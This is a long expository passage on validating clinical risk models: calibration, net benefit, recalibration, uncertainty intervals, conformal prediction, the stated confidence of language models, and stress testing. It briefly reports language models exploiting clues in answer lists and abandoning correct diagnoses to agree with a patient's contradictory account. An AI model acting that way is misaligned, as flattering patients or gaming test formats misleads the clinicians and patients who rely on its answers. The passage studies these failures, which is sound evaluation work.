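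A calibration plot has the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A smooth curve through the data should lie close to the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve is below the diagonal and underestimates it where the curve is above. Riley and colleagues show a calibration plot for a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among women with a predicted risk of 0.8, the 95% interval for the actual rate was 0.78 to 1.00, which is consistent with the prediction. Among women with a predicted risk of 0.2, the interval was about 0.25 to 0.45, so the model probably underestimated their risk.

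The plot can reveal faults that the intercept and slope miss, because a wavy curve can still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. But it needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, and they think it defensible to report only the intercept and slope in smaller studies. The Salzburg study had 34 cancers, far too few for a reliable curve.

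The biopsy clinic seldom learns the outcome for men it sends home, so it can't tell from its own records whether the calibration curve is accurate below the threshold. It could trace these men through a cancer registry or, for a limited period, offer a biopsy to men on both sides of the threshold. Unless it does one of these, it can call the model well calibrated only for men above the threshold.

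Nobody should expect a model to reach strong calibration. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) describes an argument that it isn't strictly desirable either, and that moderate calibration should be the goal. A moderately calibrated model will not, on average, do worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whatever the threshold, which is one reason to accept the lower standard. Hoessly points out that moderate calibration is sufficient for this but not necessary. A model that gives half its patients a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, when their real risks are 90% and 10%, is miscalibrated but never does worse than either simple policy.

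### What a single number hides

Many studies reduce calibration to one figure. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long a popular choice, sorts patients into risk groups and produces a p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the grouping is artificial, the test often fails to detect miscalibration, and the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

Machine learning researchers prefer the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by stated probability, find the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

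A model can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless. If the software told each of the clinic's 1,000 men that his risk was 20%, all the predictions would fall in one bin with an observed rate of 20%, so the ECE would be 0. Models with similar ECEs can also differ in how useful their confidence is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, reports two models with almost the same ECE, 0.197 and 0.199. One had an average confidence of 100% and was right 80% of the time, and its confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.500). The other model's confidence helped slightly (an AUROC of 0.607).

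ECE also does not depend on where the errors fall relative to the decision threshold. Suppose the clinic's model displays a risk of 60% for 200 men, of whom 80% have cancer. This error adds 0.04 to the ECE but changes no decision at a 10% threshold. If the model displays 8% for 200 men, of whom 14% have cancer, the error adds only 0.012, but the clinic sends home 28 men with cancer because their displayed risk is below the threshold.

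The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so it mixes calibration with discrimination, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) notes. It also depends on how common the disease is. Telling every man the local average risk gives a Brier score of 0.16 where 20% have cancer and 0.05 where 5% do, though the prediction is equally uninformative in both places.

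Real patients either have the disease or don't, so all of these measures include some chance error. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) avoids this error by using simulated patients whose true risks are known and fitting the calibration slope directly to those risks. A hospital doesn't know its patients' true risks, so it should look at the plot and its confidence band before any summary figure.

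### How miscalibration turns into harm

Hoessly rewrites net benefit in a way that shows what overestimation costs. Let s be the share of patients flagged and r the rate of disease among them. True positives are then s × r of all patients and false positives s × (1 − r), so

net benefit = s × r − s × (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = s/(1 − t) × (r − t)

In the biopsy clinic at a threshold of 0.10, s is 0.6 and r is 185/600, or 0.308. The formula gives 0.6/0.9 × 0.208 = 0.139, as before. The last bracket is the rate of disease among flagged patients minus the threshold, and it has more weight when the model flags more patients.

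Suppose a second clinic adopts the same software and threshold, but sees men at lower risk, with only 50 cancers among 1,000 men. The model flags 400 men, of whom 36 have cancer. The rate among them is 9%, and

net benefit = 0.4/0.9 × (0.09 − 0.10) = −0.004

Biopsying nobody would be better than using the model, and biopsying everyone would be much worse, at −0.056. The model still ranks these men fairly well, since cancer is nearly four times as common among the flagged men as among the rest, but the risks it predicts are too high for this clinic.

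Hoessly also splits the formula to show how much the miscalibration changes the net benefit. If the average displayed risk among the flagged men is 27%, the model appears to offer a net benefit of 0.4/0.9 × (0.27 − 0.10) = 0.076. But their real rate is 18 percentage points lower, which reduces the net benefit by 0.4/0.9 × 0.18 = 0.080.

Overestimation is most likely to do this kind of harm when the threshold is above the rate of disease, as it is here. Underestimation is most dangerous when the threshold is below that rate, because people whose real risk is above the threshold then go home untreated, and treating everyone may be better than using the model. The first clinic, with a threshold of 10% and a cancer rate of 20%, should therefore worry more about underestimated risks.

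The second clinic couldn't be certain from these figures that the model was harmful. With 36 cancers among 400 men, the 95% interval for the cancer rate is roughly 7% to 12%, which includes the threshold. But the clinic would have no good evidence that the biopsies were worthwhile, and it should first correct the predicted risks.

### Recalibration

The simplest correction changes only the intercept. Suppose the second clinic's data give an intercept of −1.5. The software then subtracts 1.5 from every man's log-odds, which multiplies his odds of cancer by 0.22. A displayed risk of 10% becomes 2.4%, and only men whose displayed risk was above about 33% still reach the 10% threshold. If there are 120 such men and 20 of them have cancer, the net benefit rises from −0.004 to 0.009. The clinic finds 16 fewer cancers but does 264 fewer unnecessary biopsies, which is a good exchange if a missed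 cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The clinic should confirm the improvement on new patients, since the correction will seem slightly better than it is when tested on the data used to fit it.

If the slope is wrong too, the clinic can estimate a and b together and apply the whole equation to each man's log-odds. Isotonic regression is more flexible and replaces the predicted risks with a rising series of steps fitted to the observed rates. With enough data, researchers can re-estimate every coefficient, as they did for the coronary model in Innsbruck. Methods that can change more of the model need more data, so a small clinic should probably adjust only the intercept.

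None of these methods is guaranteed to work. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports a model with excellent discrimination whose higher predicted risks were still too extreme after isotonic regression. The paper attributes this to training that gave extra weight to one class of patients. That may be only part of the explanation, because such weighting distorts the risks in a systematic way that isotonic regression should undo if there are enough data.

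Changing the intercept, or multiplying the log-odds by a positive slope, leaves the order of the patients unchanged. If a model ranks patients badly, these corrections will give calibrated risks that are nearly the same for everyone. Recalibration also can't correct a bad outcome label, because it will only fit the risks more closely to the wrong rate. And the correction can go out of date. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* gives periodic re-estimation as one reason surgeons came to rely on the established cardiac scores.

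Errors in subgroups are harder to see because they can cancel out. Hoessly gives an example with 100 patients and a threshold of 50%.

| Group | Displayed risk | Patients | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

We can expect 40 of the 50 patients with a displayed risk of 80% to have the condition, and 10 of the 50 with a displayed risk of 20%. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, so recalibrating it on all the patients together would change nothing. But the ten flagged men have a real risk below the threshold and get a treatment they would be better off without, while ten women who need the treatment don't get it.

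Recalibrating men and women separately would solve the problem here. The model would then treat all the women and none of the men, and the net benefit would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. But somebody has to think of checking that division, and each group must be large enough for a useful estimate. A hospital can do this for sex, age bands and perhaps the larger ethnic groups, but not for every combination of them.

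### Uncertainty about one patient's risk

Calibration concerns groups of patients with the same predicted risk. A model can pass all these checks and still predict a risk for a man that would have been quite different if the developers had happened to recruit other patients. Riley and colleagues call this instability and recommend measuring it with the bootstrap.

The developers draw patients at random from their data, returning each one before drawing the next, until they have a new data set of the original size in which some patients appear several times and others not at all. They rebuild the model from scratch on this data set, including any selection of predictors, and use it to calculate one patient's risk. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 estimates of that patient's risk, and the middle 95% form an uncertainty interval. The method works for any kind of model, though it takes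 a lot of computing for a large neural network.

Riley and colleagues applied it to models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one model with data on 40,830 patients and another, in the same way, with a random 500 of them, only 35 of whom had died. The second model estimated one patient's risk at 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor could not tell from this whether the patient's risk was fairly low or very high.

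Most tools do not show such intervals. CRASH, an online calculator for head injuries, is an exception. In one example, it estimates a 54-year-old's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for head injuries, gives only a single figure.

Taking uncertainty into account can also change the risk estimate itself. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or more. His estimated risk is 0.051 from the fitted model, which is above his threshold, but the average of his bootstrap estimates is 0.047, which is below it. The estimates differ because risk is not a linear function of a model's coefficients, so the average risk from many models need not equal the risk from one fitted model. Riley and colleagues regard the average as more accurate.

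The example is correct, but the stakes are small. A threshold of 0.05 means the man considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a risk of 0.047, the expected net benefit of a biopsy is 0.047 × 19 − 0.953 = −0.06, so having one would leave him worse off by 6% of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Anyone this close to his own threshold loses very little by choosing wrongly. The width of the interval probably matters more in practice, because he can use it to judge whether it is worth getting more information first, such as another scan.

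### The case against showing intervals

Some statisticians think that putting an interval around a predicted risk is an unnecessary complication. A risk of 0.3 already expresses uncertainty, and with an interval the patient also has to understand how uncertain the 0.3 is. Decision theory gives this objection some support, because someone who has to choose now, with no chance of learning more, should act on the average risk however wide the interval is.

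An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution about communicating this kind of uncertainty to patients. It says the information may be distressing and hard to understand, and that nobody yet knows the best way to present it.

Riley and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that developers calculate an interval and make it available, but not that every patient be shown it. Regulators and guideline groups need the interval to judge whether a model rests on enough data. It can also show that a model's predictions are less certain for some groups, as one study of patients starting chemotherapy found for Black patients. Some patients also ask about uncertainty. A relative of someone with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. The relative thought that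 knowing the uncertainty might have changed the treatment.

This reply seems convincing for the people who choose and approve models. The evidence is weaker for patients because it comes from conversations with patient groups rather than from trials. The same relative also acknowledged that some families would rather not know.

Bootstrap intervals also leave out the uncertainty from developers' choices, which accounted for most of the uncertainty in the large-sample ovarian tumour models. Riley and colleagues add that an interval around a badly calibrated risk isn't helpful. A narrow interval is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is right, though a wide one is a good reason to doubt it.

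### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses for each patient, rather than an interval around a risk. It guarantees that the set will contain the right diagnosis for, say, 90% of patients.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a separate group of calibration patients whose diagnoses are known. Each of these patients gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to his true diagnosis, so a high score means the model was badly wrong about him. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th-smallest score. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A man with a cancer risk of 0.10 gets the set "no cancer". A man with a risk of 0.41 gets "cancer or no cancer", which rules out neither diagnosis.

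The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces larger sets. But it requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning roughly that they could all have come from the same pool in any order. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that this is a weaker assumption than statisticians usually make, but it can still fail at a clinic with a different mix of patients.

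Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are Black. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients, and the overall figure would still exceed 90%. In a real collection of skin images, the study found that the sets contained the right answer more often than the guaranteed rate for ordinary moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma, although the overall guarantee held.

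This problem can be severe when a disease is rare. At the second biopsy clinic, a program that gave every man the set "no cancer" would meet a 95% guarantee without identifying any cancers.

A guarantee for each patient would be far more useful, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can provide one without degenerate prediction sets, such as sets that exclude nothing. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) proposes a weaker guarantee that still limits how unevenly the errors fall. Some teams instead calibrate each demographic group separately, which works for groups that are known in advance and large enough.

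*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) emphasises that the average is also taken over possible calibration groups. A hospital has only one such group, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% guarantee, the share of future patients whose set contains the right diagnosis will usually be between 83% and 95%. A larger calibration group narrows that range.

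Conformal sets seem best suited to problems with many possible diagnoses, where narrowing twenty to three helps. For a decision about one disease, they are a poor substitute for a risk estimate. The man with a risk of 0.41 can compare that figure with his own threshold, but a set containing both "cancer" and "no cancer" gives him nothing to compare. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) makes the general point that a range of plausible outcomes differs from the uncertainty about a patient's risk, and that clinicians need the latter.

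### The stated confidence of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer a medical question and, if asked, add a confidence figure. They generate that figure as text, like the rest of the answer, rather than calculating it from a formula fitted to patients' outcomes, so its calibration needs separate testing.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from an Indian medical exam collection, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The last column below gives the ECE each model would have had if it had always stated 100, which equals its share of wrong answers.

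| Model | Correct answers | ECE | ECE if it had always stated 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

An ECE below 0.10 is less impressive when compared with the ECE from claiming certainty every time. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its stated confidence was hardly better than that by this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly halved the calibration error. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

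The average ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of the threefold difference may be noise, because dividing 100 questions into bins leaves few in each, which inflates the ECE. Boie and colleagues also did not control for the difficulty of the questions. Still, their advice to report calibration for each specialty is sensible, for the same reason that a hospital should check a risk model in each group of patients.

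An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 does not necessarily mean that a model gives confidently wrong advice in at least one in ten decisions. That is true of a model that always gives a probability of 100% and is right 90% of the time, but a model that always gives 70% and is right 80% of the time has the same ECE and is underconfident.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead use the probability it assigns to each answer option. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, did this with two small open models and found severe overconfidence, with an ECE between 0.242 and 0.486. Dividing the model's scores for all the options by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. This makes the probabilities less extreme, much as a slope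 correction does for a risk model. It does not change which answer ranks highest, so the models were no more accurate afterwards.

The confidence was still useful for choosing which answers to trust. Qwen, one of the models, got 44% of the English questions wrong overall, but only 10% wrong among the fifth it was most confident about. Mariya also built conformal sets that met their guarantees almost exactly. At the 90% level, though, the sets contained 63% to 89% of the options on average, so they ruled out little.

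Changing how a model is asked for its confidence doesn't reliably improve its calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* compared several prompts for questions about medical images, and none was consistently better than the basic methods. Larger models were not always better calibrated. In one family the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.175 in the smallest model to 0.107 in the largest, while in another it stayed at about 0.20.

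A model's confidence may be a worse guide to accuracy in free text than in multiple-choice answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on explaining radiology results to patients, and found almost no relationship between their confidence and their accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.124). The models expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors. That figure means little alone, but together with the low correlation it suggests that the models were nearly always confident, whether or not they were right.

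Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that models gave the same confidence scores for patients unlike any they had been trained on as for textbook cases. Lange's team designed a framework that encourages models to hedge and to ask for missing information. It raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. The team has tried it only on written cases, and a model that asks better questions does not necessarily state better probabilities.

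### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead, using factual questions from several fields, including health and law. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, there are 3,000 questions, none of them multiple choice. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

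The rate differs widely between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon only 4%. OpenAI's models have improved a good deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse again, because Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions in October.

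A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 35, giving about 21 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 40% of the other 60, giving 24. A clinician choosing between them would need to know each model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate, preferably on medical questions alone.

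The biopsy clinic could not use either figure to judge whether a language model's estimate of a 15% cancer risk is reliable. It could instead run the model on several hundred past patients with known biopsy results, withhold those results from the model, and compare them with its estimates in a calibration plot. The clinic would have to repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model.

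## Stress-testing the model and limiting what is concluded

A calibration plot shows how well a model's predicted risks match outcomes in patients like those in the test data. The biopsy clinic also needs to know how the model will perform when a field is blank, when a new radiologist reads the scans or when a different kind of patient arrives. Two models with the same AUROC and the same calibration can perform differently in these conditions.

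### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that nearly every man with a suspicious MRI scan in a hospital's records also had a referral letter from a urologist. One model might learn to rely on the scan and another on the letter. They would score equally well on that hospital's patients, because the two almost always occur together. At a clinic where family doctors refer men directly, the model that relied on letters would miss cancers that the other one found. The developers could not have told from the training data which model to prefer.

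D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a problem they call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A procedure for building models is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

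One of their examples is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used to set some of the starting values. The networks had nearly the same AUROC on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their results varied much more on a type that the training data did not include. The ordinary test could not have shown which of the ten would work well on the new camera.

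These networks are old now, but ordinary risk models appear to have the same problem. Barreñada and colleagues built ovarian tumour models that had similar AUROCs but estimated very different risks for the same woman.

Underspecification differs from biased training data. The melanoma network failed on dark skin because its training images were of white skin, and any other network trained on those images would probably have failed too. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models it produces may work well in the new conditions, and developers can pick those out if they have a test that distinguishes them.

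The same random variation weakens claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied this for medical imaging. They took from earlier studies a typical figure for how much a score changes when researchers repeat the training with different random numbers, a standard deviation of about one percentage point. For tasks such as outlining a tumour on a scan, the standard error of the difference between methods A and B is then

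SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where SE_test comes from the limited number of test patients and the two δ terms come from the random variation in training. A larger test set reduces only SE_test. If both δ terms are 0.01, the standard error can never fall below 0.014. A method that looks one point better than its rival then has about a 24% chance of being no better, however many patients the researchers test. They would need a lead of about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%.

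The one-point figure comes from small data sets, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in large ones. The variation also matters less to a hospital that is buying one finished model and only needs to know how it performs. But it matters again when the supplier retrains the model, because the new version may behave differently even if the supplier has changed nothing else.

### Behaviour that doctors expect

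Doctors often know how a good model should behave, and that knowledge can answer some questions the data leave open. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. They asked five clinicians how each predictor should affect survival if all else stayed the same. For nine predictors, including age, tumour stage and PSA, they concluded that a higher value should never improve a man's predicted chances.

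A standard machine learning model trained on 68,345 of the men broke this rule. At some points, its average predicted survival rose as the tumour stage or PSA level increased. The team then trained a second model on the same men and constrained it to follow the rule. Both models had an AUROC of 0.77, so the usual test could not show which one made clinical sense.

The team trained pairs of models on samples of 100 to 8,000 men, 300 times for each sample size. As the samples grew, the average gap between the two models' predictions shrank at first and then levelled off well above zero. The constraints improved performance in the smallest samples, of 100 or 200 men, and did not reduce it in larger ones.

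A model forced to agree with clinicians may hide their mistakes. When Vallon and colleagues imposed constraints that contradicted clinical experience, performance fell, so the data can expose at least some false expectations. But the equal AUROCs do not confirm the clinicians' expectations. The case for the constrained model therefore rests largely on the judgment of five clinicians in a single case study. That judgment seems reliable for tumour stage, but developers should be more careful with predictors whose effects are less well understood.

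The biopsy clinic can run a similar check in minutes by raising an invented patient's PSA and seeing whether his predicted risk of cancer ever falls. A flexible model might fail this check, but a simple formula like the Radtke calculator always passes because its weight for PSA is positive and the same for every man.

### Designing the tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. Developers can measure performance separately in subgroups, measure it on data from a different source, or change one thing about a case and see whether the output changes as it should. They found that a model's result on one stress test was only weakly related to its results on others, so no single test can show that a model is robust in general. The clinic has to choose its tests, and it makes sense to start with the errors in its register that would do the most harm.

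| Possible error | Stress test | Pass mark, fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Developers counted men who never had a biopsy as free of cancer | Apply the model to a group in which every man had a biopsy, whatever his predicted risk | Fewer than 10% of the men below the threshold have cancer, and the 95% interval stays below 10% |
| The training data cover only men whom doctors had selected using MRI | Test the model at a hospital that does not select men this way, and in each age and ethnic group | The same mark in every group |
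| The software enters zero for a missing MRI score | Leave fields blank | The software never displays a risk |
| The clinic's radiologists give lower MRI scores than those in the training data | Lower every man's MRI score by one point | Net benefit stays above that of offering everyone a biopsy |

With five predictors, there are only 31 ways to leave one or more fields blank, so the clinic can test them all. It can reasonably require a pass on every one, because a single failure could mean a missed cancer and the supplier can fix the fault cheaply.

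Altering a case is useful only if the tester knows the right answer to the altered version. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a good procedure, though its questions are not medical. Most of its tests change a question's wording or layout but not its answer, and each altered question must pass a check that the numbers and the right answer are unchanged. Other tests use questions meant to have no answer, and these must pass a check that they are unanswerable. The procedure also grades each test by the actual severity of the change rather than the intended severity.

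Sending a group of men home is worthwhile only if their cancer rate is below 10%, so the model passes a subgroup test only if the upper end of the 95% interval for that rate is below 10%. Suppose 80 men from one ethnic group have predicted risks below the threshold and four of them have cancer. Their cancer rate is 5%, but the interval reaches about 12%, so the model does not pass for this group. If ten of 200 men had cancer, the rate would be the same but the interval would reach only about 9%, and the model would pass.

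The MRI test shows why the clinic should fix the mark beforehand. By the Radtke formula, a man of 65 with a PSA of 5 ng/ml, a prostate of 60 ml and a normal rectal examination has a 19% risk if the radiologist scores his scan 3 and an 8% risk if the score is 2. If the clinic's model gives the scan a similar weight, lowering every score by one point would have roughly the same effect as raising the threshold from 10% to 20%. The clinic would miss 40 cancers instead of 15, and 175 more healthy men would avoid a biopsy. If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, net benefit would fall only from 0.139 to 0.133, which is still above the 0.111 for offering everyone a biopsy.

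The model therefore passes under the limit in the table, but it would have failed if the clinic had tolerated no more than ten extra missed cancers per 1,000 men. Both limits are defensible, so a clinic that chose one after seeing the result could approve or reject the model as it pleased.

### Counterfactual images

Models that take scans as input may be less accurate on images from a new scanner. Developers often test for this by blurring images or changing their brightness and contrast, which is easy but doesn't closely resemble a change of scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried a more realistic test. They trained a program to redraw a patient's X-ray as if a different make of scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy.

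To compare these artificial images with real ones, they then trained 18 classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, each using images from only one of two makes of scanner. For every classifier, they measured how much performance changed on the redrawn images and on real images from the other make. The two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations.

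The correlation probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Performance fell when the classifiers moved from one make of scanner to the other and rose when they moved in the opposite direction. A method that got only this difference right would have a high correlation. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the changes, was much lower at 0.49. The redrawn images were therefore better for predicting whether a change of scanner would reduce performance than for predicting which classifier's performance would fall most.

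Results for mammograms were weaker. When nine classifiers that estimated breast density were tested on images from three unfamiliar scanners, the correlation was 0.69. Tests on the redrawn images predicted the direction of the change in performance correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one older scanner. They were still more informative than tests using the simple alterations, which predicted almost no change when performance fell substantially.

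The method needs images from the new scanner to train the program, but those images don't need diagnoses, so a hospital could use it soon after installing a scanner, before it had enough confirmed cases for an ordinary test. The program can imitate only the kinds of variation in its training images, and Stammel and colleagues do not claim that it predicts performance in other conditions.

### Stress tests of medical language models

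Language models score well on medical exam questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how much those scores depend on the form of the questions. They gave six models multiple-choice questions with medical images, then altered the questions in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Guessing would get about 20% right.

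| Alteration | Questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 743 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 37.3 |
| Remove the image where clinicians judged it essential | 175 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 46.3 | 3.4 |
| Shuffle the answers, keeping the image | 175 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Replace all the wrong answers with irrelevant ones, without the image | 175 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
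| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong answer | 40 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

The most worrying result is that GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images on questions that should require them. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised published questions or was using clues in the list of answers. Clues seem more likely, because its score fell to the level of guessing when irrelevant answers replaced the wrong ones, even though the right answer was still listed. A hospital that relied on the original score would overestimate how well the model reads images.

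GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same questions because it usually declined to answer. This was the lowest accuracy in the test, but it would be the best result in a clinic, since a model with no scan to read should not offer a diagnosis. Anyone scoring a stress test therefore has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

The other results are less clear. Shuffling the answers raised GPT-5's score by eight questions with the image and lowered it by ten without the image. Changes of that size in 175 questions could easily be due to chance. The swapped images may simply have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 still chose the new right answer about half the time, so it was making some use of the image.

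Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on 240 written cases, each in a clean version and a stressful one. The stressful versions had irrelevant detail, everyday language, emotional language, events out of order or a patient whose story contradicted the test results. In a sixth set, only the patient's sex, age or place of residence differed between versions. On the clean version of a test about urgency, five of the seven models got 39 of 40 cases right.

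| Model | Correct judgments reversed when the patient contradicted the tests | Judgments that changed with the patient's sex, age or residence | Average information score under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4 of 40 | 4.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 4 of 40 | 5.06 |
| Qwen3-Max | 15% | 6 of 40 | 3.95 |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 7 of 40 | 4.60 |
| Qwen-Int4 (compressed) | 5% | 6 of 40 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 27% | 6 of 40 | 0.62 |
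| Qwen3-8B with extra medical training | 50% | 13 of 40 | 0.49 |

In one contradictory case, a patient denied drinking although his blood tests pointed clearly to alcoholic liver disease. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in the clean version of the case but not in the contradictory one. Shen and colleagues blame training that rewards agreeable answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The compressed model shows how a single measure can mislead. It reversed the fewest judgments, so it looks the most stable of the seven. The last column, which combines how many of the relevant facts a model extracted with how accurate and concise it was, shows that it extracted little useful information from the stressful cases. Its answers probably stayed the same because the patient's story had hardly any effect on them. (The scores in this column are higher than the published formula allows, presumably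 because of some rescaling, so only the comparison between models is meaningful.)

The rankings of the leading models are tentative. GPT-5 reversed nine judgments and DeepSeek two, but this difference is barely statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons. The worse results after medical training come from one small model, so they don't show that such training is harmful in general. Clinicians at a single institution wrote all the cases, and another language model marked most of the answers.

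All the models in the 2025 tests are at least a year old. The 2026 tests added Gemini 3 Pro, but neither study covered the models that were leading in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These may well do better, since Gu and colleagues found that newer models were more accurate than older ones even under stress. A hospital considering a current model should repeat the tests with it, preferably on cases that could not have been in its training data.

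### How much a stress test can establish

A stress test can only reveal failures that someone thought to look for. The developers of a sepsis model released in 2018 could not have tested it on patients with Covid-19. A clinic also cannot test every combination of conditions, and a model that works with a new scanner and with older patients may still fail on older patients scanned with the new machine.

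It is also uncertain whether poor stress-test results predict harm to patients. The chest X-ray study has the best evidence of this kind, but it predicted performance on real images, not patient outcomes. Shen and colleagues say that only studies of models in use could show whether their measures predict real outcomes. Such a study might run the same stress tests at many hospitals before launch, then count missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatments. Until then, it seems wise to give more weight to tests that resemble real clinical problems, such as a missing scan, than to tests that shuffle the answers to an exam question.

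A clinic usually learns more when a model fails a realistic test than when it passes. If the software displays a reassuringly low risk when the MRI score is missing, the clinic knows the software is unsafe in that situation. If the software passes, the clinic still doesn't know how it performs for men whose scores are present but wrong. An unrealistic test can do harm, because a clinic that rejects a good model for failing it will keep doing biopsies that the model would have avoided.

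### From a score to a conclusion

Test results have to be turned into a claim about what the model can do, and it is easy to claim too much. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to justify what they conclude from a pupil's marks. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so the method makes researchers state those assumptions and check them. It has four steps:

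1. Define the inference, including whom and what it covers.
2. State the conditions that must hold for the inference to be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again with the narrower version.

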